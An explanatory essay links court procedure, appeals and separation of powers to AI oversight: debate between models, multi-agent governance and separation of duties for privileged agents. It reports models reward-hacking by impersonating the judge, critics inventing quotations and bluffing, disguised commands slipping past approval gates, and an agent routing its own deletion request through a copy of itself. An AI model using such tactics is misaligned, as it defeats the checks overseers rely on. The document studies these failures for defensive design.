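A scientist can ignore a critic for years, but a party to a lawsuit who fails to answer a claim will usually lose, and a judge or jury eventually has to decide. Legal systems differ in how the facts reach the judge or jury. In adversarial procedure, used in the United States, England and most former British colonies, each side looks for evidence that helps its own case and attacks the other side's witnesses and arguments, and a neutral judge or jury decides between them. In inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, a judge leads the investigation, chooses the witnesses and does most of the questioning.

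### Why two partisans can find more than one neutral investigator

Opposing lawyers can bring out the truth even though neither is looking for it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave an influential explanation of why. Suppose two firms both claim a disputed $100,000, and an arbitrator will split the money equally unless the evidence favours one of them. There may be good evidence for either firm, for both or for neither. An investigator takes a week to search for one firm's evidence and succeeds 40% of the time, whether or not the other search succeeds. Nobody can see how hard an investigator works, so pay can depend only on the arbitrator's decision.

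A single investigator needs a bonus for decisions that give the money to one firm, because a bonus for an equal split would reward doing nothing. Looking into only one firm's case earns the bonus 40% of the time. Looking into both earns it only if exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). If both succeed, the arbitrator splits the money, just as if the investigator had found nothing. The second week of work adds only eight percentage points, so the bonus has to be 12.5 weeks' pay to make that week worthwhile, and two weeks of work then cost six weeks' pay on average. If each search succeeds at least half the time, the second week adds nothing, and no bonus is large enough.

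Now suppose each firm has its own investigator, who earns a bonus only if that firm gets all the money. Each investigator earns the bonus 24% of the time, when their own search succeeds and the other fails. A bonus of about 4.2 weeks' pay makes the search worthwhile, and the two weeks of work cost two weeks' pay on average. Partisans are cheaper than a single investigator because neither has to do a second search that might cancel out the first. They also make it harder to hide evidence. A single investigator who finds strong evidence for both firms can earn the bonus by concealing half of it. A partisan will also conceal unfavourable evidence, but the other side has a reason to look for it.

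The argument depends on the assumption that nobody can observe the investigator's effort. That is often reasonable for people, but an AI agent's operator can log every file the agent opens and every search it runs, and could reward or train it for thoroughness directly. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* offers a case for opposing parties that doesn't depend on effort. In Shin's model, adversarial procedure is better even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties, because the arbitrator can put the burden of proof on the party more likely to have evidence and rule against that party if it produces none.

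Other models are less favourable to advocates. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, assume that an adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while an ideal neutral investigator averages a sample. Neither method is always better. The parties know more than the investigator, but an advocate who finds one unusually favourable piece of evidence will present it, whereas averaging would reduce its influence.

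The laboratory evidence is mixed as well. Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) staged disputes in which one side privately knew a fact that damaged its own case, and compared how often the fact came out when a judge investigated and when the opposing parties did. The judge did better if the opponent had no inkling of the fact, while the parties did better if the opponent had a clue and so knew what to ask about. This is only one artificial setting, but it suggests that an agent assigned to attack another agent's work needs the files behind it as well as the finished report.

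Advocates also have to be reasonably well matched. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost. It still concludes that inquisitorial procedure may be better, because the state then controls all spending on investigation. Under adversarial procedure, a defendant's wealth limits how much evidence the defence can gather, so poor defendants may get much worse justice than rich ones.

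### Appeal as a way of finding errors

Trial judges and juries make mistakes under either procedure. One remedy is an outside appeal, in which a separate body can reverse the decision. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that a society may do better to pay for a second court than to improve the first, because the losing party often knows whether the court made an error and an appeals process can use this knowledge cheaply.

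Suppose trial courts decide 1,000 cases and get 100 of them wrong. An appeal court reverses 80% of the wrong decisions it hears and 20% of the right ones. If winning is worth $100,000, an appeal is worth $80,000 on average to a party who wrongly lost and $20,000 to one who rightly lost. If an appeal costs $50,000, only parties who wrongly lost will appeal. The appeal court then hears 100 cases instead of 1,000 and corrects 80 of the 100 errors. If appeals were free, every loser would appeal, and the court would also reverse 180 of the 900 correct decisions.

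Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, questions the result that only legitimate appeals are brought. If only wronged litigants appeal, a judge can infer from the appeal itself that the trial court made an error, and can reverse every time. But then every loser has a reason to appeal, and the inference no longer holds. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, defends the original assumption that appeal judges consider only what happened at trial and infer nothing from the appeal itself. Real courts instruct judges to decide on the record, but an AI judge that has learned from thousands of past appeals might learn to treat an appeal as evidence of error, even if no one intended it to.

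The cost is also hard to set. A $50,000 fee deters wronged parties who can't afford it and everyone whose case is worth less than that. If all losers have the same budget and the same amount at stake, as copies of an AI agent could, a single fee works much better.

The possibility of appeal may also affect the first decision. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that judges decide more carefully to avoid being appealed, so the appeals process can improve decisions even in cases that no one appeals. But a judge who expects a higher court to catch mistakes may take less care, like the checkers in series whom Sah and Stiglitz described.

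Data on real appeals fit Shavell's account only loosely. Eisenberg and Heise (2009) followed civil trials that ended in 2001 in 46 large American counties. Appeal courts reversed 41.5% of the outcomes that defendants appealed and 21.5% of those that plaintiffs appealed. Most appeals failed, so either many losers appealed correct decisions or the appeal courts left many errors in place.

American death-penalty cases get far more review than others. Liebman, Fagan and West (2000) studied death sentences from 1973 to 1995 and found that state and federal courts had overturned 68% of the fully reviewed sentences because of serious errors. The most common errors included grossly incompetent defence lawyers and prosecutors who withheld evidence, both failures of the contest between advocates that the trial relied on. Correction was also slow, with an average of about nine years between sentencing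 and execution for sentences that survived every stage.

### Errors that appeals do not reach

Even the extensive review of death sentences misses innocent people. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) examined the cases of 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004. By the end of 2004, the authorities had exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6%. This understates the rate of wrongful convictions, partly because many prisoners leave death row when a court reduces their sentence to life in prison. Lawyers and courts then give much less attention to whether they are guilty, and exonerations become rare.

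Gross and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how many patients would eventually relapse if all of them stayed under observation. They estimated that at least 4.1% of the prisoners, or about 300 people, would have been exonerated if all had remained under threat of execution, with a margin of error from 2.8% to 5.2%. They call 4.1% a conservative estimate of the share who were innocent, because some innocent prisoners would never be able to prove it. Most of the difference between the 117 actual exonerations and the estimated 300 exists because no one kept investigating those prisoners' cases.

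Some errors never come before an appeal court. Appeal judges mainly review how the trial judge handled the law. They usually accept the trial court's findings of fact and consider no new evidence, so if an eyewitness honestly identified the wrong person and the trial followed the rules, there may be nothing to appeal. American prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal, so appeals can't correct a wrongful one. The great majority of American convictions come from guilty pleas, which leave the defendant few grounds for appeal. Similarly, an AI agent that hears appeals by rereading the first agent's transcript could find faulty reasoning but not a false document in the file.

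### Debate between AI models

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI models with an adversarial procedure in which a second model argues against the first model's answer. They were worried about tasks too hard for people to judge. If a person can't tell a good answer from a bad one, training on that person's ratings will reward answers that merely look good.

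In one protocol for debate between AI models, two copies of a model see a question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the side that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and training makes each copy better at winning. The debate serves to improve training, so once the model is in use, it can answer without debating.

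"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to survey every possible destination. A skilled opponent would have raised a better objection to Bali if there were one, so the judge can rely on one line of argument between strong debaters instead of examining all the others.

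The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent wherever the opponent probes, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a claim about the number of primes below some large number. There are 78,498 primes below a million, but suppose Alice gives a different total. Bob asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of these counts must also be wrong, and Bob picks it. Alice then has to split that half, and so on. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

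In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick calculations can directly check answers to problems in NP, a class where every correct answer has a short proof. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real models don't debate perfectly and people are not algorithms.

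"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which a simple image classifier served as the judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance. This was a favourable test, because the debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not invent them.

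### Arguments too tangled to refute

The prime-counting debate works because Bob can calculate which half is wrong. Beth Barnes and colleagues ran debates between people on physics questions and found that debaters could not always find the mistake. A dishonest debater could make a long argument that everyone knew contained a mistake, but nobody could locate it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

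A similar halving game shows how it arises. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that the number is not prime, but no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one claim is false but has to guess which. If he guesses wrong, Alice defends a true statement and wins.

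In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol in which Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can check.

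If one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only about a tenth. If Alice hides a false claim the same way at the next level, Bob's error shrinks to about a hundredth. Alice's reward depends on the size of the error, so obfuscation earns her almost nothing. In legal terms, the protocol moves the burden of proof from Bob to Alice, because she now loses if nobody can find the flaw, as Bob did in the original debate.

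This also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. Bob can cast doubt on a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its steps. The theorem's guarantee that an honest prover will win therefore applies only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. A claim that most studies support a drug is fairly stable if two-thirds of them do, since a few bad studies wouldn't change the majority. A proof with a hundred steps that all have to be right is much less stable. If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them even if they are correct.

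The computation needed for Bob's guaranteed strategy also grows exponentially with the number of claims at each step, so Alice can split an argument into only a few parts at a time. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found the error, fixed it and joined the paper as authors. The revised version appeared in July 2026, about a year after the first.

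### Does debate help the judge?

Two studies from 2024 shaped later experiments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave AI debaters a story that the judge could not see, and found that debate helped both human and AI judges answer questions about it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and found that judges did not reliably do better with debate than alone. Both studies also tested consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI adviser, like a court that hears only one lawyer.

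In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can change a mistaken belief. They recruited 507 people for experiments on ten unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, and arranged for about half to begin with a false belief about their topic. In the main experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser instead of a debate, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

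An accuracy of 57.6% is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but not good enough to rely on. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Having people discuss the case in a group after reading the debate did not improve accuracy.

Human judges also respond to tactics that have nothing to do with the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each read a debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as padding its speeches, using needless jargon or slipping in a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers kept only debates in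 which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI models, so an average debater's tricks might have less effect. Training a debater to win, however, would favour tricks that work.

Speaking order mattered more. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side telling the truth spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. AI judges can have the opposite bias. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found a significant advantage for the second speaker. A court can't easily try a case twice with the lawyers in reverse order, but AI debates can easily be run in both orders to guard against this bias.

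Debate helps AI judges less consistently than it helps people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, it was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. That instruction may have made the model play a role instead of weighing the arguments. These judges are also well behind today's best models.

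*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge, using five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution and also acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree with it. The weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three pairs, the judge scored 14 to 16 points higher with debate than when it heard only the proposer, on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs.

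In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism as if it were a witness's testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation makes sense, because an advocate helps a court by pointing to something it can verify.

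A single round of criticism produced nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. A group of AI agents that only has to check finished work may therefore need just one agent to answer, one to criticise and one to decide.

Carro and colleagues also tested AI juries. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a lone copy with the correct view gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone copy with the wrong view switched to the correct one only 17.7% of the time. Forcing the jury to agree made its verdicts worse. In juries of seven from different model families, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These jurors also had different invented personal backgrounds, which may explain some of the gain. Mixing models does not always help much. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points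 because strong judges make many of the same errors.

### Training models to win

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training, where it is harder to get right because the debaters have thousands of attempts to discover what persuades the judge. The main danger is reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. They compared training in which the judge saw only the solution with training in which a second copy of the model criticized the solution before the judge evaluated it. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement and did not give them to the judge.

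Without a critic, the solver soon learned to cheat by impersonating the judge in comments added to its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time, and its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic, while training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two-point gain because, on a task with no answer key, nobody would know when to stop training before the cheating took over.

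In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length, so the researchers imposed a limit of 150 words or fewer. When they used a weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations or accused the solver of misreading the question. They instructed the critic to admit when a solution was correct, but it had almost stopped conceding by the end of training because it earned points only when the solver lost. Letting the solver reply helped the weaker judge considerably. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Elasky and colleagues' findings, because their critics had not been trained to win and so had not learned to bluff.

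*Research update*, a 2026 progress report by Wells and colleagues, describes a critic that behaved even worse. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct work. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that the solution looked right, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. The solver's accuracy still improved, so a dishonest critic may be tolerable in training if people will use only the solutions. But a group of agents that uses debate to decide whether to accept work also needs correct verdicts.

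### What a debate lacks that a court has

AI debate has the basic structure of a trial, with opposing sides, a chance to reply and a judge who belongs to neither side. The two debaters are usually copies of the same model, so neither side has a more skilled advocate, which is an improvement on a trial. Debate can also allow a kind of cross-examination that is impossible in court, in which one side questions a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate that doesn't know what has been said since. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can in theory resolve from those in the class PSPACE to those in a more complex class called NEXP.

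But a trial judge in an American court can keep misleading evidence from the jury, and lawyers may not make up documents. The judge in an AI debate usually reads whatever the debaters write. A program could easily prevent some abuses by comparing every quotation with its source, removing capitals and bold type, and deleting remarks falsely attributed to the judge. Subtler tactics are harder to filter. Only 30% of the participants in the study by Liu and colleagues could tell which side had used a trick, although those who could were less likely to agree with that side. People whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Instructing judges to concentrate on such evidence might help, but these people may just have been better at the task.

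Debate between AI models also has no penalty for perjury. A witness who lies in court risks prison, but a critic that invents a flaw loses at most one debate, and often wins it. Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to vote automatically against any debater caught lying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) relaxed this rule in its experiments with human debaters. Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty for a critic if the solver can show that its attack is spurious. This would work well against invented quotations, which are easy to expose. It would work less well against vague complaints that a proof is "incomplete", and if the judge is easily fooled, a debater could win by falsely accusing its opponent of lying.

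The most important feature of courts that AI debate lacks may be appeal to a higher court. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the verdict becomes the training reward and the judge never changes, so a trick that fools the judge once will keep earning rewards. An appeal could interrupt this. The losing side would stake some of its reward on a review by a stronger model or a person, and lose the stake if the review upheld the verdict. Shavell's argument assumes that the loser knows when the judge has made a mistake, and some evidence suggests that debaters would. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly instead of for winning, it learned to classify them accurately.

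As in a journal for agents, the appeal would have to go to a different model or to a person. Changing the judge matters even more for value deviations, where no answer key exists. On questions of opinion, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models tended to argue for the side that matched the judge's stated profile, even when their own earlier answers had favoured the other side. If the appeal judge had the same leanings as the first judge, both debaters might make the same case to it, and the appeal would correct nothing.

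## Separation of powers in constitutions and among AI agents

An appeal court can reverse a government's decision only if the government can't dismiss the judges or stop paying them. Constitutions protect judges through the separation of powers, which divides government among a legislature that makes laws, an executive that carries them out and a judiciary that settles disputes about them. Some designers of AI collectives now copy this division by having different parties make the rules, act on them and judge the results.

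### Means and motives to resist

The classic argument for the American version is in *The Federalist*, essays that James Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to support the proposed US Constitution. Opponents complained that the Constitution mixed the three powers, for instance by letting the president veto laws. In *Federalist No. 47*, Madison agreed that putting all three powers in the same hands was the very definition of tyranny, but denied that the branches had to be completely separate. He saw danger in one branch holding the whole power of another. A partial share of that power, such as a veto, lets one branch check another.

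Several states had already written the boundaries between the branches of government into their constitutions. According to *Federalist 48* (1788), experience had shown that such provisions were "greatly over-rated", because legislatures everywhere kept expanding into the work of the other branches.

Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788) describes a separation of powers designed to work with flawed officials: "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Each branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and should not control their pay. Each also needs the constitutional means to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so. For example, a president who wants to keep the powers of the office will veto a bill that removes them, even without caring about the Constitution.

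Madison allowed some exceptions. He thought it might be best to let the other branches choose judges, because judges need special qualifications and those with permanent posts would soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. He also did not think a veto was enough by itself. A president might be too timid to use an absolute veto on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

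AI agents have already shown this timidity. In a conference simulated by Xie and colleagues, the program chair could overrule any recommendation but almost never did. Developers can give an agent a veto in software, but the agent has no salary or career to defend, so its motive for using the veto must come from its training or instructions.

### When dividing power makes things worse

*Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) turned Madison's argument into an economic model. Elections discipline politicians only imperfectly, which leaves room for abuse of power. In the model, dividing power between an executive and a legislature reduces this abuse if the two bodies have conflicting interests and policy needs the consent of both.

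A simplified example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a government collects $100 million a year. Voters can't stop politicians from stealing some of it, but they can vote out anyone who steals too much. Each politician values next year's money at 80% of this year's, so a steady income is worth five times its yearly amount (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). A single ruler can take the whole $100 million once and lose office, or take less each year and stay. Voters have to tolerate theft of $20 million a year, because a ruler allowed any less would gain more by taking everything at once.

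If power is divided between two officials who can each draw on the treasury without asking the other, either could take whatever the other leaves. To deter both from doing so, voters have to let each take about $16.7 million a year, or $33.3 million in total, so this division makes matters worse. *Separation of powers and accountability* (Persson et al., 1997) calls this a "common pool" problem, like that of several fishing fleets in one lake.

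Theft can fall well below $20 million a year if the executive sets the total, the legislature decides who gets it, and no money moves without the consent of both. The executive gains little by raising the total, because the legislature will keep most of the extra and both will lose the next election. The legislature would like a larger total but can't set one. But if the two agree in advance to share the proceeds, they are in the same position as a single ruler, and voters again lose $20 million a year.

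Requiring both bodies to consent is a check in series, in Sah and Stiglitz's terms. Their two checkers had no stake in the decision, but Persson and colleagues' politicians are willing to collude, so a conflict of interest between them matters a great deal. For AI agents, this implies that adding a second agent with its own access to the company's accounts increases the risk. Requiring the second agent's signature reduces the risk only if the two agents have no common reason to sign.

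### One party in every branch

In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that political parties often remove this conflict of interest. They were challenging the idea that each branch's ambition checks the others', which NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* describes as an orthodoxy that schoolchildren can recite. A senator's career depends more on the party's success than on the Senate's power, and a senator who defends the Senate against a president of the same party may lose votes and allies. As The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) summarises the argument, the parties check one another, so the checks weaken when one party controls both branches.

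American history offers some support. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* points out that Congress investigated Watergate, domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and the Iran-Contra affair when Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. It also lists the impeachments of Andrew Johnson in 1868 and Bill Clinton in 1998, when Republicans controlled Congress and a Democrat was president. A Democratic-majority House has since impeached Donald Trump twice.

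The Cato Institute, which campaigns for limited government, adds that Democratic presidents began all four major American wars of the 20th century with the approval of Democratic Congresses, and that a Republican president and Congress began the Iraq war. This evidence is weaker, because Democrats controlled the Senate when it authorised the Iraq war in October 2002, and a Democratic Congress authorised a Republican president to fight the 1991 Gulf War. The Cato Institute also notes that voters had chosen divided government for most of the previous fifty years. Many of the famous investigations would therefore have fallen in periods of divided government even if party control made no difference.

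Parties are also less united than the objection assumes. In 1937 a Senate with a huge Democratic majority blocked Franklin Roosevelt's plan to add justices to the Supreme Court. Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, argues that scholars who focus on fights between the parties underestimate the fights within them. Such divisions can also weaken checks. A post on the law blog Balkinization, *Party Divisions and Separation of Powers* (2020), describes how disagreements among House Democrats delayed the first Trump impeachment inquiry for many months and narrowed the charges. Party control clearly affects how hard Congress looks for wrongdoing, but doesn't fully determine it.

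An AI collective whose rule-maker, executor and judge are all copies of one model resembles a government in which one party controls every branch. If training has led the model to put a passing score ahead of an honest result, all three copies will probably do so. Members of a human party at least have rival ambitions and different voters to please, while the copies differ only in what their designers give them.

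Copies have some advantages in this comparison. A copy doesn't need another copy's endorsement or risk its retaliation, and it can be instructed to oppose the others, as in debates between two copies of a model. Opposing instructions can create the conflict that the economists' model requires, but they can't make a copy notice a mistake that its training makes it likely to miss.

Besides separating the branches of government, Madison relied on the variety of citizens in a large country, which has so many interests and religious sects that a majority will rarely unite to oppress the rest. A group of agents built from one model lacks this variety. Some constitutions address one-party rule by giving the losers of an election real power to govern, which Fontana (2009) calls "government in opposition". Similarly, a group of agents could reserve one branch for a model from a different company than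 the others. This would only partly help, because rival companies' models share many errors.

### AgentCity: agents legislate, software executes, people judge

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) follows the constitutional model more literally than most. It covers agents that belong to different owners and do business with one another on the open internet, where no single company can inspect or instruct all of them. In its design, agents make the rules, fixed software carries them out, and people settle disputes and impose sanctions (penalties for established violations).

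Suppose a group of agents has to build an online service. One of them proposes a way to split the work, and at least five agents must sponsor it. The agents see data on past performance, discuss the proposal for up to three rounds in random speaking order, and rank all the alternatives. Each agent has one vote, and at least 60% must take part. The alternative that wins the most head-to-head comparisons goes to an automatic check, which rejects it if, for example, it exceeds the budget or gives one branch another's powers.

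A clerk agent then fills in a template to turn the decision into a smart contract, a program that runs automatically on a blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Ruan and Zhang chose smart contracts because an agent's reasoning is hard to inspect, while anyone can read the contract the agents have agreed on.

Other agents bid for the tasks on price and reputation. Before anyone evaluates its work, a winning agent must submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its activity log so that it can't rewrite the log afterwards. Software freezes the task if the agent's behaviour differs too much from its usual pattern. A panel of at least five people with no connection to the agents involved can then lift the freeze or penalise the agent's owner.

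Penalties fall on the owner because the owner has money and legal standing. Each owner pays a deposit, and cheating is unprofitable if the expected penalty (the chance of detection times the deposit times the share forfeited) exceeds the gain. If the system catches half of all cheats and takes half of a $1,000 deposit, the expected penalty is $250, so any fraud that gains more than $250 is still profitable.

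In some respects the design meets Madison's requirements well. The agents write the rules for each task but can't change how the system calculates their reputations, and the panel can punish but can't propose rules. Unlike any branch described in *The Federalist*, the executive is fixed software and has no ambition. It won't defend its powers, but nobody can bribe it or appeal to its party loyalty. The agents' lack of access to its code protects it.

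The method for catching conspiracies is less convincing. The system flags agents that submit nearly identical rankings as a possible voting bloc. Ruan and Zhang calculate that a bloc of five would stand out clearly, but they assume that honest agents' rankings are unrelated. Honest copies of one model would also produce similar rankings. In a group of such copies, the system would have to flag most members or raise its threshold so far that it could miss real conspirators.

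Ruan and Zhang also treat the clerk agents as trustworthy, although they run the debates and write the contracts. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that if most agents turn hostile and the human panel is compromised, the system has no defence, because the software will execute bad laws as written.

They preregistered an experiment, fixing their predictions before collecting the data. The experiment would compare four levels of governance, with ten runs at each level. In each run, 200 agents would go through 200 rounds of shared production, with 15% of the agents instructed to act as adversaries. Halfway through, the researchers would remove twenty of the most reputable agents, add fifteen hostile ones and declare one finished project defective. They predicted that agents under the full system would finish at least eight of ten projects and that ungoverned agents would finish fewer than four.

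The experiment's runs were still in progress when the paper was written, and it gives no results beyond small pilot studies, which established only that the set-up worked. Even a complete success would leave the human branch untested, because a program with fixed decision rules will stand in for the panel. Real panels get tired, disagree and miss things, and Ruan and Zhang concede that the program will make adjudication look more consistent than it would be with people.

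Both authors work for the NetX Foundation, which is developing a blockchain for agents. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), the working paper behind the project, puts that blockchain and its token, $NETX, at the centre of the proposed agent economy. This is a reason to want an independent test of the design and to ask which parts of it need a blockchain, though it doesn't make the design wrong. A public ledger is most useful when the agents' owners don't trust any one party to keep the records. A company that runs all its own agents could get much the same separation by storing the rules and logs where the agents can't write to them.

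### Separation of duties for agents with real privileges

Companies have long used a simpler arrangement called separation of duties, a rule that no one party can complete a sensitive action alone. In a bank, one employee may prepare a large payment and another approve it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built and measured a version for agents that can run commands and change files on a computer.

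The system has four roles. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate, which is a fixed program with 17 rules, allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. An executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. Jing compares this to the old Chinese system of Three Departments, in which one department drafted decrees, another reviewed them and a third carried them out.

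Approval has to cover the exact file that will run. An early version approved only the description of an action, so an agent could get approval for a harmless file and then swap in a harmful one. Making the executor check the file again immediately before running it raised the share of these attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Approvals also had to expire after one use so that agents couldn't reuse them.

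Jing tested the system on 54 harmless tasks and on attacks that included 117 dangerous commands disguised, for example, by writing a protected folder's address in an unusual way.

| Arrangement | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

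A sandbox is a barrier in the operating system that limits which files a program can change. The sandbox accounts for all of the last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, and also for the refused tasks. The gate refused no harmless task, but it allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox had closed. Matching the two sets of permissions more closely might therefore prevent some of the refusals.

Simply telling a model to seek approval worked much worse. When Jing gave three models this instruction, 94.7% of their decisions on disguised attacks let the attack through. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Jing counted an action as approved whenever a model or the gate asked for approval, assuming that an unsupervised agent would grant its own request. The instruction would have looked better if an attentive person had reviewed the requests.

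The figures for the sandbox come partly from a simulation. When Jing ran 66 relevant attacks on the real sandbox, five (7.6%) took effect, which is close to the simulated rate. But they were not the five attacks the simulation had predicted, and one deleted a file on another drive that the sandbox was supposed to protect. One independent researcher did the study on one Windows computer, so other systems could have quite different weak points.

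Record-keeping caused a problem that matters more as the number of agents grows. When eight processes wrote to the log at the same time, 31% of the entries disappeared, and an auditor reading the log would have had no way to know that evidence was missing. A fix stopped the losses but made each entry take about 4.5 times as long to write.

Most of the measured protection comes from a fixed gate and a sandbox. The experiment is therefore good evidence for placing limits outside the model, but little evidence about whether one AI agent can reliably restrain another. Jing did not test collusion between agents, but quotes a warning about it from the risk-management company Kovrr. Separation of duties works for people because "a human cannot approve their own request", but an agent can approve its own request by routing it through another agent.

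Suppose an agent wants to delete a customer database, and the rules require a second agent's approval. The agent starts a copy of itself, tells the copy that the database is obsolete, and asks it to approve the deletion. The log records two parties, but the first agent chose the second and supplied everything the second knew about the case. Madison's rule about appointments applies almost unchanged. The agent that makes a request should not be able to create, select or instruct the agent that approves it. The approver should also look up the facts for itself.

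### More agents, or more parties who must agree

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring separation of duties by finding, for each sensitive action, the smallest group of people or agents who can bring it about by any available route. If a bank's case handler can pay a client directly, the smallest group is one, but it is two if a payment reviewer also has to approve. This is a better measure than the number of agents, which doesn't show whether a system separates duties.

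Adding an agent can therefore have opposite effects. Chen and colleagues call it authority replication if the new agent can also perform the action alone, and authority separation if the action can't happen without the new agent's consent. For example, a company replicates authority if it hires a second cashier and gives them a key to the safe. It separates authority if it fits a second lock and gives each cashier the key to only one of the locks.

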